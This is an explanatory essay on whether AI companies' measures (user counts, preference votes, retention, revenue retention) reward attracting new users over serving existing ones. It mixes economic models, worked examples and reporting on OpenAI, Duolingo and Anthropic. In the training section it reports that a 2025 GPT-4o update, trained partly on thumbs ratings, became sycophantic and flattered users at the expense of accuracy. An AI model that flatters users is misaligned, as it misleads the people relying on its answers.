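# Whether AI companies' measures reward winning new users over serving existing ones well

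## The common measures and what they leave unsaid

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The companies that make assistants need numbers to judge whether a product is doing well and which of two versions to release. They count how many people sign up, use the product each week and pay. They also ask users to rate answers, and they train later models on the ratings. eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had around 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026.

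A company can collect numbers like these within hours or days. The benefits of using an assistant may take months to show, and companies rarely learn whether a conversation later changed what the user did or knew, as Anderson, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026). A company that relies on the quick measures could therefore become good at attracting people and pleasing them at first without becoming as good at helping them over time. Researchers and the companies disagree about how much this happens.

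### One user, from sign-up to cancellation

An imagined user, Martin, has a bookkeeping exam in late April and opens an account with an assistant on 3 March. This counts as a sign-up, which means one new account or, for a phone app, one download. The total number of sign-ups rises by one whatever Martin does next, and it never falls.

Cumulative downloads of Sora, OpenAI's app for making and sharing short AI videos, kept rising while the product failed, so that total alone would not have shown the decline. The app passed a million downloads within five days of its launch in autumn 2025, faster than ChatGPT had, according to Broderick and Bumas in *OpenAI's Sora 2 started off scorching hot. Things have slowed down since*. New downloads on Apple's phones then fell from nearly 2.7 million by the end of October to 1.5 million in December. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars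 a day*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the number of users peaked at about a million and then fell to around 500,000. In March 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI would discontinue the app (*OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*, 2026). Computing costs, copyright trouble and competition all contributed to the closure, so it doesn't measure what users got out of the app.

On his first evening, Martin asks for an explanation of depreciation. The screen shows two answers side by side, and he picks the longer, friendlier one. This is a preference vote, a person's choice between two answers to the same prompt after reading them. Martin votes before trying any exercises with the explanation he chose. The company pools many votes into a win rate, the share that one model wins against another, so a model that wins 560 votes out of 1,000 has a win rate of 56%. Public ranking sites, or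 arenas, turn the same kind of vote into Bradley–Terry ratings, scores whose differences give expected win rates. Later, Martin presses the thumbs-up button under another answer. A thumbs rating also records approval on reading, but it covers a single answer without a comparison and comes only from people who choose to press the button.

Martin uses the assistant on most days in March, so he is an active user, meaning someone who uses a product at least once in a given day, week or month. For its regional counts, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a person as active if they sent a message in the seven days before the start of the month. Martin would count the same whether he asked one question about a train time or forty about ledgers. The monthly figure is always at least as large as the weekly one, because every weekly user is also a monthly user. But Mobile Dev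 Memo's *The WAU effect* argues that the weekly figure is easier to inflate, because a company can time its releases to the reporting window.

In the last week of March the company places Martin in an A/B test, a trial that assigns users at random to two versions of a product and compares them. Because assignment is random, the two groups differ only by chance and by the version they received, so a difference too large for chance must come from the version. The company still has to choose what to compare. Before releasing a model, OpenAI has looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). A test that compares thumbs ratings measures only first reactions, however well it is run.

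Retention is the share of a cohort (the people who joined at a given time) still using or paying for a product after a stated interval. Martin started paying on 10 March, sat the exam on 25 April and cancelled three days later. In the March cohort, he counts as retained one month after sign-up but not at three months.

This record fits two different histories. Martin may have learned the material, passed, and no longer needed help. Or the assistant may have done his practice questions for him, and he felt well prepared but failed. The sign-up, vote, thumbs-up, active weeks and cancellation would be the same in both cases, and the company's data does not include the exam result, which is what he came for.

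### How approval becomes a training signal

Ratings also shape the next product. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to answers that people would probably approve of. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model scores far more answers than people could, so training spreads what the raters overlooked along with what they noticed. None of this depends on how things turned out for the rater a month later. Anderson and colleagues attribute the omission partly to the fact that data on later outcomes are sparse and noisy, and training comes to rely on whichever signal is plentiful.

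Companies can add other signals to the reward model's score or use them in its place, and the combination affects how the model behaves. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, using an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was markedly sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its later, still preliminary assessment was that several changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which it believes had kept sycophancy in check, so the thumbs ratings were probably one cause among several.

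### Three readings of lasting benefit

Lasting benefit is what a person gains from an assistant over weeks or months, judged by results and by their own later view. People who set out to measure it usually settle on one of three readings:

- **Results achieved:** the exam passed, the program that runs, the dispute settled.
- **The person's own later judgement:** whether, some weeks on, they are glad they took the advice or wish they hadn't.
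- **Wellbeing:** how well the person's life is going, which psychologists assess with questionnaires on mood, loneliness and social ties.

Anderson and colleagues define wellbeing by a person's longer-run functioning, though it is easy to confuse with feeling good. They give the example of an athlete in the gym, who may be in considerable discomfort and proud of it.

The readings often agree, but when they conflict, choosing a measure also means choosing between them. Results and later judgement can differ because people misjudge what they have learned. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) warn that learners who use AI to get past a skill gap they needed to close can come away with a false sense of competence. Martin might look back gratefully on a tool that taught him nothing. "Results" can also refer to either the work or the worker's own ability.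 The same paper cites a year-long study of cancer specialists whose early productivity gains came with a gradual loss of expertise.

In a randomised trial, a stronger wish for AI companionship did not come with better emotional health. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk with an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They assigned some people to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss politics. On 100-point scales, the personal group relied on the model more, by 8.6 points, and wanted AI companionship in future more, by 7.5 points. Their emotional health at the end of the month was slightly worse than the politics group's, by only 0.06 of a standard deviation, and the researchers suspect a missed opportunity more than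 any direct harm. Even so, a company that treated reliance and the wish for more as signs of benefit would have wrongly concluded that the personal group was better off.

One quick measure in that trial did move in the same direction as the wellbeing result. Participants rated helpfulness straight after each session, and the personal conversations scored 4.3 points lower than the political ones. The trial also varied how hard the model tried to befriend people. The befriending versions scored higher for being engaging but no higher for being helpful, and they made no detectable difference to emotional or social health. So an early rating need not mislead, but it seems to matter a good deal whether the company asks users if the conversation was helpful or if they enjoyed it.

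It also matters who decides what counts as serving a user well. Martin might want quick answers and not mind that he will learn less from them. Denton and colleagues note that standards of wellbeing differ between people and cultures, and Anderson and colleagues propose that users opt into a wellbeing mode and have the right to overrule the assistant when it pushes back. No single reading of good service suits every case. A coding tool can be judged mostly by its results, but advice about a marriage may have no result that anyone could check, which leaves the person's later judgement and wellbeing as the measures.

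### The case for trusting return and payment

Many people in the industry would say that this overstates the difficulty, since users are adults with alternatives. A first visit proves little, but someone who comes back in the third month knows what the assistant does for them, and someone who pays is giving up something else to have it. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) takes return visits as a sign of usefulness on these grounds, though it grants that often "less time in the product is a sign it worked". The venture capital firm a16z similarly argues that by about month three, most hobbyists have left and the remaining customers have found uses they value.

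OpenAI found that six months after signing up, ChatGPT users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task, though the figures exclude people who sent nothing in the 28 days after opening an account. The increase suggests that novelty is not the main attraction, since use driven mainly by novelty ought to shrink.

Economists have also tried to put a price on access. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) made about 1,900 American users hypothetical offers of between $1 and $500, chosen at random, to give up all AI tools for a month. From the responses, they estimate that the average user would need $124.50, and 12% turned down even $500. Three-quarters of the sample paid nothing for these tools, so on this evidence most of the value goes to users. The median was only about $11, so a minority with very high valuations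 pulls up the average. The estimates also leave out effects such as digital addiction and lost expertise. They measure how much people want to keep the tools, and a dependent user would also demand a high price to give them up.

How well return visits and payment show that users are served well depends on whether people choose what they would want on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when the guest is hoping that someone will move the bowl. If the guest had emptied a bowl of salad, refilling it would be the right response.

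Their model, which they built for feeds of posts and videos, splits the user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, and treats the reflective side's preferences as the person's own. Each item is worth *v* on average to the reflective side until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to continue with probability *q*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of doing something else. With probability *p*, the impulsive side carries on regardless. On these assumptions the average session contains 1/(1−*q*) items that the person wanted, plus *p*/(1−*p*) that they did not, and its net value is

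(*v* − *W*)/(1−*q*) − *W*·*p*/(1−*p*).

Suppose *v* is 1.5, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9. If a redesign raises *p* from 0.5 to 0.8, the average session grows from 11 items to 14, while its value to the user drops from 4 to 1. At *p* = 0.9 the value would be −4 and the user would stop visiting, because in this model the user's reflective side decides whether to visit.

That last assumption favors the industry's argument. If people decide on reflection whether to come back, return visits are much better evidence of benefit than time spent, since nobody would return to a product that leaves them worse off. But they are evidence only that the benefit is above zero. The user in the example kept returning while three-quarters of the value disappeared, so a company comparing the two designs by return visits would have seen no difference. And if people open the app out of habit, return visits are not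 even evidence of some benefit. Deliberate return is a fair assumption for someone with a bookkeeping question, but a much less safe one for someone who opens a companion app at midnight.

### Two gaps

When a company uses a measure to choose between two versions of an assistant, or between two uses of its staff and computers, does the measure favour the option that wins new users, even when the other would bring existing users more lasting benefit?

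Two gaps could produce that outcome, one between new and existing users and the other between first reactions and later results. They overlap because a person who joined yesterday can give only first reactions, but closing one gap does not necessarily close the other. The GPT-4o update went to people who already used ChatGPT, and the problem was that the company asked them too soon. A study that followed newcomers for six months would capture later results but include no established users. A company could also limit its preference votes to people who had used the product for two years and still be collecting first reactions.

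Recent estimates of the value of AI tools show how a growing total can hide a gap between new and existing users. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American users valued these tools at $172 billion a year in March 2026, and Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* put the figure at $183 billion in July. All of that growth came from additional users, while the average value per user fell slightly. People who had the tools in March may have valued them less by July, or their valuations may have held steady while newcomers, who had less use for the tools, pulled the average down. Telling which happened would require separate figures for the two groups.

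## Working out whose experience a measure counts

When an assistant's weekly users rise by 2%, some people have changed what they do, and a company can work out who they are. This week's active users are last week's, minus the people who stopped, plus the people who joined and those who came back after a break:

active users now = active users before − leavers + new users + returning users

The change in the total is therefore new users plus returning users minus leavers. A satisfied user who would have stayed anyway is counted in both weeks' totals, so she cancels out of the difference whether the product has become much better for her or slightly worse. She also cancels out of a comparison between two versions, because she would be active with either. The result depends on marginal users, people close enough to joining or leaving that a small product change can alter their choice.

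Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, uses a finer version of this breakdown, sorting everyone who has ever used the app into seven groups each day. Four of the groups make up the daily total: people on their first day, people who were also active in the past week, people returning after one to four weeks, and people returning after a month or more. The weekly total adds people who were active in the past week but not today. The monthly total adds people who last opened the app between one and four weeks ago, some of whom have left for good. If Martin, the bookkeeping student, last used his assistant on 28 April, the day he cancelled, he would still count as a monthly user on 20 May and would count as a leaver by June.

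### A total that rises while benefit falls

Suppose an AI assistant has 100 million weekly users who each gain 10 units of lasting benefit, or 1,000 million units in all. The company then makes it more fun to try but less useful for serious work. One million existing users leave, and the rest now gain 9 units each. Three million people join and gain 2 units each.

| Group | People | Change in active users | Change in total benefit |
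|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed | 99 million | none | −99 million |
| Left | 1 million | −1 million | −10 million |
| Joined | 3 million | +3 million | +6 million |
| All | | +2 million | −103 million |

Active users rise 2%, to 102 million, while total benefit falls to 897 million units. About nine-tenths of the loss falls on the people who stayed, and their loss doesn't affect the count of active users. The newcomers would have to gain more than 36 units each to make up for the whole loss. If the company had instead raised everyone's gain from 10 units to 11, without attracting or losing anybody, it would have added 100 million units of benefit and left the number of active users unchanged. A company that chose between the two changes by active users would therefore have picked the worse one.

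Total benefit would instead go up if the 3 million newcomers were students with no other tutor and gained 40 units each. If a company's product has a million users and a hundred million people could use it well, the company has good reason to think mostly about the people it hasn't reached. But the user count would be 102 million whether the newcomers gained 2 units or 40.

### Designing for the customer at the edge

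In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence studied a monopolist that chooses its product's quality as well as its price. He showed that the firm may choose an inefficient level of quality because prices carry no information about how much quality is worth to people who would buy anyway. *Multidimensional Platform Design*, by Veiga, Weyl and White, restates the logic. A firm weighs the effect of a quality improvement on its costs against how much more it can charge, which depends on the improvement's value to marginal customers, who are only just willing to buy, and not on its value to loyal ones.

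Suppose 100 customers each pay $20 a month, and serving them costs almost nothing. Fifty are devoted and would pay up to $30. The other fifty would leave if the price rose at all without an improvement that they cared about. The firm is considering two improvements, each of which costs $150 a month:

- **An expert feature** is worth $4 a month to each devoted customer and nothing to the rest, so $200 in total. If the firm charges for it, the other fifty leave. Even at $34, the most that the devoted customers would now pay, revenue falls from $2,000 to $1,700.
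- **A beginner feature** is worth $2 a month to each marginal customer and nothing to the devoted ones, so $100 in total. The firm can raise everyone's price to $22, and revenue rises by $200.

The firm builds the beginner feature, which is worth less than it costs, and the devoted customers pay half the bill.

The argument also applies to the many assistants that are free. In place of a price, Veiga and colleagues allow for anything that all users dislike and the company profits from, which would include advertising. A free service can show more advertisements until marginal users are about to leave, however much the other users mind.

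The direction in which a product's design is skewed depends on how loyal users differ from marginal ones. *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms* (Weyl, 2009) gives two contrasting examples. Loyal American Express cardholders care more than marginal ones about how many shops take the card, so the company puts too little effort into signing up shops. Loyal New York Times readers dislike advertising more than marginal readers do, so the paper may carry too much of it. Weyl offers both examples without data and mentions research suggesting that readers may not dislike advertising at all.

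Tan and Wright (2018), in *A Price Theory of Multi-sided Platforms*, a comment on the published version of Weyl's paper, found that Weyl had misstated his key formulas. Read correctly, the formulas explain a platform's incentives at the margin, but the total distortion in its prices can be very different from what those incentives suggest. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect platforms to favour marginal users, but it is a poor guide to how much harm results.

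### Why people stay when a product gets worse

In the worked example, 99 million people kept using a product that had become less useful to them. They may have had nothing better to move to. They may also have faced a switching cost, which *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 2005) describes as an investment in one seller that the buyer would have to make again with another. Its examples include closing one bank account to open another and learning a new software package. With an assistant, the investment might be months of saved conversations or practice in phrasing requests that work.

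Suppose an existing user gets 10 units of benefit from her assistant. A rival would give her 8, but the trouble of switching would cancel out 2 of them. She stays as long as her current assistant gives her at least 6, so the company could reduce her benefit from 10 units to 6 and still count her as active.

Competition for new customers can, in principle, make up for higher prices charged to existing ones. Farrell and Klemperer's *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006) models two identical sellers and one customer over two periods, where neither seller can commit to a future price. Suppose supplying the customer costs $10 per period and switching sellers costs the customer $4. In the second period, the rival can't charge less than $10 without losing money, so the existing seller can charge just under $14. Both sellers anticipate this and cut their first-period price to $6 to win the customer. The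 customer pays $20 over the two periods, the same as if switching had been free.

Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is seldom this simple. Sellers may spend the expected profit on marketing instead of on better opening offers. They can also exploit locked-in customers through low quality as easily as through high prices, and future quality is hard to specify in a contract. An AI company could do this without changing its subscription price by giving new accounts its best model and generous limits, then restricting access to the model and lowering the limits.

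The theory does not always predict that companies will favour new customers, though. A company that has to make everyone the same offer must weigh profit from existing customers against the chance to win new ones. The more customers it already has, the more it gains by charging them a high price, so large firms tend to keep prices high and leave new customers to smaller rivals. Economists call such firms "fat cats". In one model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, faster market growth lowers prices again. Switching costs reduce the penalty for neglecting existing users, but whether a company uses that freedom to win new users or to take immediate profit depends on its size, its market and its growth targets.

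There is less evidence on switching costs than theory. Farrell and Klemperer found only a few studies that measured them directly. In one, households behaved as if changing their brand of breakfast cereal cost an average of $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Unlike users of AI assistants, cereal buyers have no saved conversations to lose, so habit alone may keep people from switching. Subscription data can help to show how much habit affects users of AI assistants.

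### When advertising changes the answer

Ivan Vendrov applied the argument to consumer software in his 2023 Substack essay, *The Tyranny of the Marginal User*. He argued that companies that test each change by its effect on user numbers end up designing for people who barely care whether they use the product, and making it worse for the people who liked it most.

How a company earns money can determine whether this happens. An assistant might have two kinds of user: hobbyists, who value it but use it briefly, and casual users, who value it less but use it for far longer if it entertains them. A focused design attracts 100 hobbyists, who each use it for 5 hours a month. A broad, chatty design keeps only 40 of those hobbyists but adds 50 casual users, who each use it for 30 hours a month.

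With a $10 subscription and no advertising, the focused design earns $1,000 a month and the broad one $900, so the company keeps the focused design. If the company also earns 20 cents of advertising income for each hour of use, the focused design earns $1,100 and the broad one $1,240. The company then switches to the broad design, and 60 hobbyists leave as a result.

This result holds only if the people who value the product most use it least. That may be true of some hobbyists, but it seems unlikely for programmers who work with an assistant all day. If the people who value it most also use it most, advertising income gives the company a reason to keep them. The result also depends on running costs. If each hour of use costs 15 cents in computing, the focused design comes out ahead again, by $1,025 to $985. Assistants cost more to run per hour than most websites, so conclusions about social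 media may not apply to them.

### Where the argument fails

None of this matters much if new and existing users want the same thing. Both groups presumably want correct answers and short waits, so improving these to attract newcomers helps everyone. It is less clear that they want the same tone or amount of explanation. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), found that early adopters were disproportionately male, that the gender gap later narrowed dramatically, and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. Newcomers to ChatGPT have therefore differed demographically from its first users. They may still want the same assistant, but a company should check before assuming so.

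A company can also make different offers to different customers. Weyl assumes that a company has only a limited ability to charge customers different prices, but assistants already come in free and paid versions. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models a platform that sets quality, price and advertising for different groups of customers. As advertising income depends more on quality, the platform improves the middle group's version until it matches the top group's, and the two plans merge. So fewer versions need not mean worse service if better answers bring in more advertising money.

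When users can leave easily, the user count is far more sensitive to existing users' experience. If a rival in the worked example offered 9.5 units and switching took no money or effort, everyone would have a reason to leave when the gain fell from 10 to 9, and the company's user numbers would collapse. In a market like that, nearly all existing users are marginal users. But the count still depends on what rivals offer. If every assistant got worse by the same amount, nobody would gain by switching, and the count might hardly change.

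Existing users who are about to leave are marginal users too, and a company that depends on renewals has a direct reason to look after them. Raising the return rate also often adds more users than raising sign-ups by the same percentage. Suppose a million people join a product each week and 90% of one week's users come back the next. The total settles at 10 million, because at that size a million people also leave each week. If sign-ups rise by 2%, the total settles at 10.2 million. If the return rate rises by 2%, from 90% to 91.8%, it settles at about 12.2 million, because each person kept this week can be kept again next week.

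Duolingo found something similar, according to its former product chief (Mazal, in *How Duolingo reignited user growth*). For years it had run most of its growth experiments on new users first, and by 2018 growth in its daily users had slowed to single digits. Mazal's team simulated raising each return rate by 2% every quarter for three years. Raising the rate for current users, those active today and at least once in the previous six days, increased daily users five times as much as the next best option. The company formed a team to work on that rate and stopped prioritizing new-user retention. Daily users grew 4.5-fold over four years, though expansion abroad, marketing and other projects also contributed.

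In these simulations, the current-user return rate affected the number of daily users six times as much as the number of monthly users. Mazal expected that raising the monthly figure substantially would require new ways to attract people. A company that changed its target from monthly to daily users would therefore have reason to move staff from work on newcomers to work on regulars, even if neither group's needs had changed.

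Duolingo is good evidence that growth targets don't always favour new users, but weaker evidence that existing users ended up better off. Its successes included better-timed reminders, leaderboards that increased learning time by 17%, and improvements to the streak, which counts the days in a row someone has used the app. More study probably helps people learn a language, but time spent doesn't measure how much they learned, and a long streak gives someone a reason to open the app even when the lesson is of no use to them.

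### Who counts, and when

Ratings avoid a problem with user totals, where new users can offset those who leave. A contented user who would never leave can still press thumbs-down, and when she votes for one of two answers, her vote counts as much as a newcomer's. But it counts the same however much the choice matters to her.

Whose experience an A/B test measures depends partly on who visits while it runs. *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors, although daily visitors are only half of all users. A short test of average satisfaction therefore gives extra weight to the most frequent visitors, the opposite of the marginal-user problem. Under the conditions the paper considers,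 doubling the test's length roughly halves this bias. If the company instead compares how many people are still active at the end, the result depends on the marginal users among those who visited. Neither comparison includes people who would join only after hearing about the new version from a friend.

The table lists the people whose experience can change each figure, and the moment at which it does so.

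| Measure | Whose experience moves it | At what moment |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-ups and downloads | People without an account | Before first use, on reputation or curiosity |
| Thumbs rating | Users who choose to press the button | Just after reading one answer |
| Preference vote and win rate | Anyone who votes, whether new or established | On reading two answers |
| Arena rating | Visitors to the ranking site who choose to vote | On reading two anonymous answers |
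| Reward-model score | The people whose earlier choices trained the model | When they made those choices, before the scored answer existed |
| Daily active users | Mostly regular users who might skip a day or drift away | Each day |
| Monthly active users | People who join, return after a long gap or stop altogether | Any one use in the month, so a departure can show up weeks late |
| Messages sent or time spent | The heaviest users above all | During use |
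| A/B test | People who turn up during the test, frequent users above all; if it compares user numbers, the marginal ones among them | Within the length of the test, often days or weeks |
| Retention | Members of one cohort who are close to leaving | At the stated interval after joining |
| Paid renewals | Subscribers who are thinking of cancelling | At each renewal date |
| Follow-up survey or test of results | Everyone who responds, including people who have left if the company contacts them | Weeks or months after use |

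## Which numbers AI companies act on

An AI company can track sign-ups, preference votes, daily users and renewals. It shows its priorities when it has to choose between two of these measures, for example when a new version wins more preference votes but regular users come back to it less often. Companies seldom explain such choices in public, so outsiders have to infer a company's priorities from its launches, leaked targets, investor reports and public statements.

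### Ranking the evidence

A launch decision made when a company's measures disagree is the strongest evidence of which ones it acts on. If a version raised daily use but expert reviewers disliked it, and the company released it anyway, then daily use mattered more to the company than the reviewers' opinion. Releasing a version that did better on every measure doesn't show which one the company prioritizes.

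Internal targets show staff what managers will ask about at the end of the quarter, and they influence many small choices that never come up in a launch meeting. But a company may enforce only a few of the targets it sets.

Figures reported to investors rank third. A company that misstates them in a securities filing risks legal penalties, so the numbers are usually reliable. But managers choose many of them to make the company look attractive, so a user count in an earnings report is better evidence of what investors want to hear than of how engineers choose between two versions of a product. Statements of purpose rank last, because they are easy to make and outsiders can seldom check them.

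The most informative evidence, companies' targets and their arguments about product launches, is also the hardest to get. Filings are public, but this evidence usually comes out through leaks, lawsuits and interviews with staff, often after something has gone wrong. Uneventful decisions, including good ones, mostly stay private.

### OpenAI's stated aims and its reported targets

Two newspapers have described OpenAI's internal measures in some detail, so those measures can be compared with the company's stated aims. In the August 2025 statement that defended return visits, OpenAI also said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left "having done what you came for". It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, which would reduce time spent if they worked. It said that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, but gave no figures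 for that or for completed tasks.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the reporters that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial among colleagues who were used to judging their work by how impressive a research demonstration was. By April 2025, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

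In October 2025, two months after the public statement, Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. The newspaper's account of the message comes from four employees with access to the company's internal chat. The article doesn't describe the memo's other goals, which may have included one about completed tasks.

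Duolingo's experience suggests that a target for daily users does not necessarily favour winning new users over serving existing ones. Suppose 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on an average of 3.5 days each, so that 400 million use it on a typical day. OpenAI could reach 420 million by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by getting its existing users to open ChatGPT on an average of 3.675 days a week, about one extra day every six weeks. The extra day would count towards the target whether or not the person needed ChatGPT that day.

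*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reproduces a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on the "code red" of December 2025. According to the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks and concentrate on ChatGPT. The memo's top priority was to improve the model through "better use of user signals", and Altman gave the example that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", a public arena where Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken OpenAI's models. The user signals included people's choices between pairs of answers in ChatGPT, which OpenAI had already used in training under the name LUPO.

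The code red priority, a high arena rank, is further from lasting benefit than the Code Orange goal of daily use. Daily use at least depends on what people do after they have tried the product, while some arena voters may never use ChatGPT. A high rank is also good publicity among people who haven't chosen an assistant yet. But other parts of the code red would benefit established users. *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* lists advertising among the delayed projects, and the Journal reported that Fidji Simo, who led OpenAI's products, wanted a faster and more reliable chatbot and wanted users to discover the value of existing features before the company built new ones.

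OpenAI's launch decisions offer mixed evidence. It released the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 despite an internal team's objections to its tone. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered people less. Many users found the new model cold, and Altman restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. That gave existing customers the model they liked, though it may not have been the one that served them best. In December, executives overruled employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2 to improve it.

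The Journal's report also describes an earlier "code orange", in the spring of 2025, which put more resources into dealing with sycophancy, so these decisions don't show that OpenAI would pursue growth regardless of harm. The goal for daily users is also consistent with the August statement, since OpenAI had said openly that it watched return visits. But as far as has been reported, OpenAI set a numerical target and a deadline only for return visits, not for completed tasks.

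### The defence of return visits

Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, defended return visits to Hill and Valentino-DeVries as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". It made the same defence in its August statement, where it also argued that helping people earns it more money, because those people will want ChatGPT to do more for them and will subscribe long term. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI balances user feedback against expert review and extensive testing.

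There is also a practical reason to use the measure. The company can see whether Martin, the bookkeeping student, comes back on Thursday, but when he closes the window it can't easily tell whether he has understood depreciation or given up.

The financial argument is weaker, because a company can profit from habit whether or not the habit helps the user. OpenAI's chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that use becomes deeper and more persistent as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", and that this predictability strengthens the company's finances. But someone who opens ChatGPT every morning because they are lonely is as predictable as someone who opens it because it saves an hour of work. Research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social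 outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used it more, so this doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does show that people who use a product often aren't necessarily doing well.

### What the companies publish

Published user counts are hard to compare because some are weekly and others monthly. According to International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026), Friar put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion in November 2026, and Google announced in August that Gemini had passed 1 billion monthly users. A monthly count includes more occasional users, so ChatGPT's lead is probably wider than these figures suggest. User growth can also hide a falling market share. ChatGPT gained roughly 300 million weekly users in 2026, yet the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that its share of the assistant app market had fallen to 46.4%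 by May.

Claude looks like a minor product by these standards. The research firm Emarketer forecast that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT, according to MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration*. But Anthropic took in $16.3 billion from metered use of its models and from subscriptions in the first half of 2026, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, citing Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before first selling shares to the public.

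Investors had been waiting for evidence about Anthropic's existing customers. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said before the filing that user retention and contract length would show where the company really made its money. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention of about 900%. Companies usually calculate this figure by taking the customers they had a year ago and comparing what those customers pay now with what they paid then:

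net revenue retention = what last year's customers pay now ÷ what the same customers paid a year ago

Net revenue retention excludes new customers, so it avoids the main weakness of a user count. The 900% figure means that last year's customers were paying nine times as much as a year earlier. PitchBook (2026) had conservatively estimated 140% in June. Lorica (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO* that the customers' spending grew from a small base, which makes large percentages easier to reach.

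Net revenue retention can also hide dissatisfied customers. Suppose ten firms each spent $1,000 a month on trials last year. Five have since stopped, four still spend $1,000, and one now spends $86,000. Monthly revenue from the group has risen from $10,000 to $90,000, so net revenue retention is 900% even though half of the customers have left.

A single small customer has little effect on Anthropic's revenue. Sacra reports that just over 11,900 customers, each worth at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, brought in 74% of that revenue, or $26.1 billion, and about 40 million smaller customers brought in the rest. That averages roughly $2.2 million per large customer and $230 per small one, so losing one average large customer would cost Anthropic as much revenue as losing more than 9,000 small ones.

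Anthropic's filing also has a figure closer to what customers gain. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Existing customers who switch can save that money on work they were already doing. But the figure doesn't show whether the work was worth doing, or whether anyone still valued it a month later.

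After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and published an estimate that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries equate to 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures concern wellbeing, but they don't show whether ChatGPT caused the problems or how much other users benefited.

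Of these figures, cost per task comes closest to measuring the benefit to existing customers, but none of them measures whether long-standing users become better off over time.

| Published figure | Whose experience can move it | How it could improve without lasting benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of ChatGPT, monthly users of Gemini | People who join, return or leave | More people try the assistant briefly |
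| Messages per day six months after joining ChatGPT | People who were active in their first 28 days | Poor answers lead to more follow-up questions |
| Anthropic's net revenue retention | Existing customers, in proportion to spending | One large customer's bill grows |
| Anthropic's cost per task | Customers who move to the newer model | The same unhelpful work becomes cheaper |
| OpenAI's estimates of users in distress | Vulnerable users | Fewer people show distress, and nobody else gains |

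### What each source of revenue rewards

With a fixed-price subscription, a company earns more by keeping a customer longer, but not by getting her to use the product more. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and her use costs $5 in computing, the company is left with $15. If her use costs $25, the company loses $5. The company therefore has good reason to make sure light users find the fee worthwhile, but little financial reason to prolong anyone's conversations. It also has a reason to limit its heaviest users, who may benefit most from the product.

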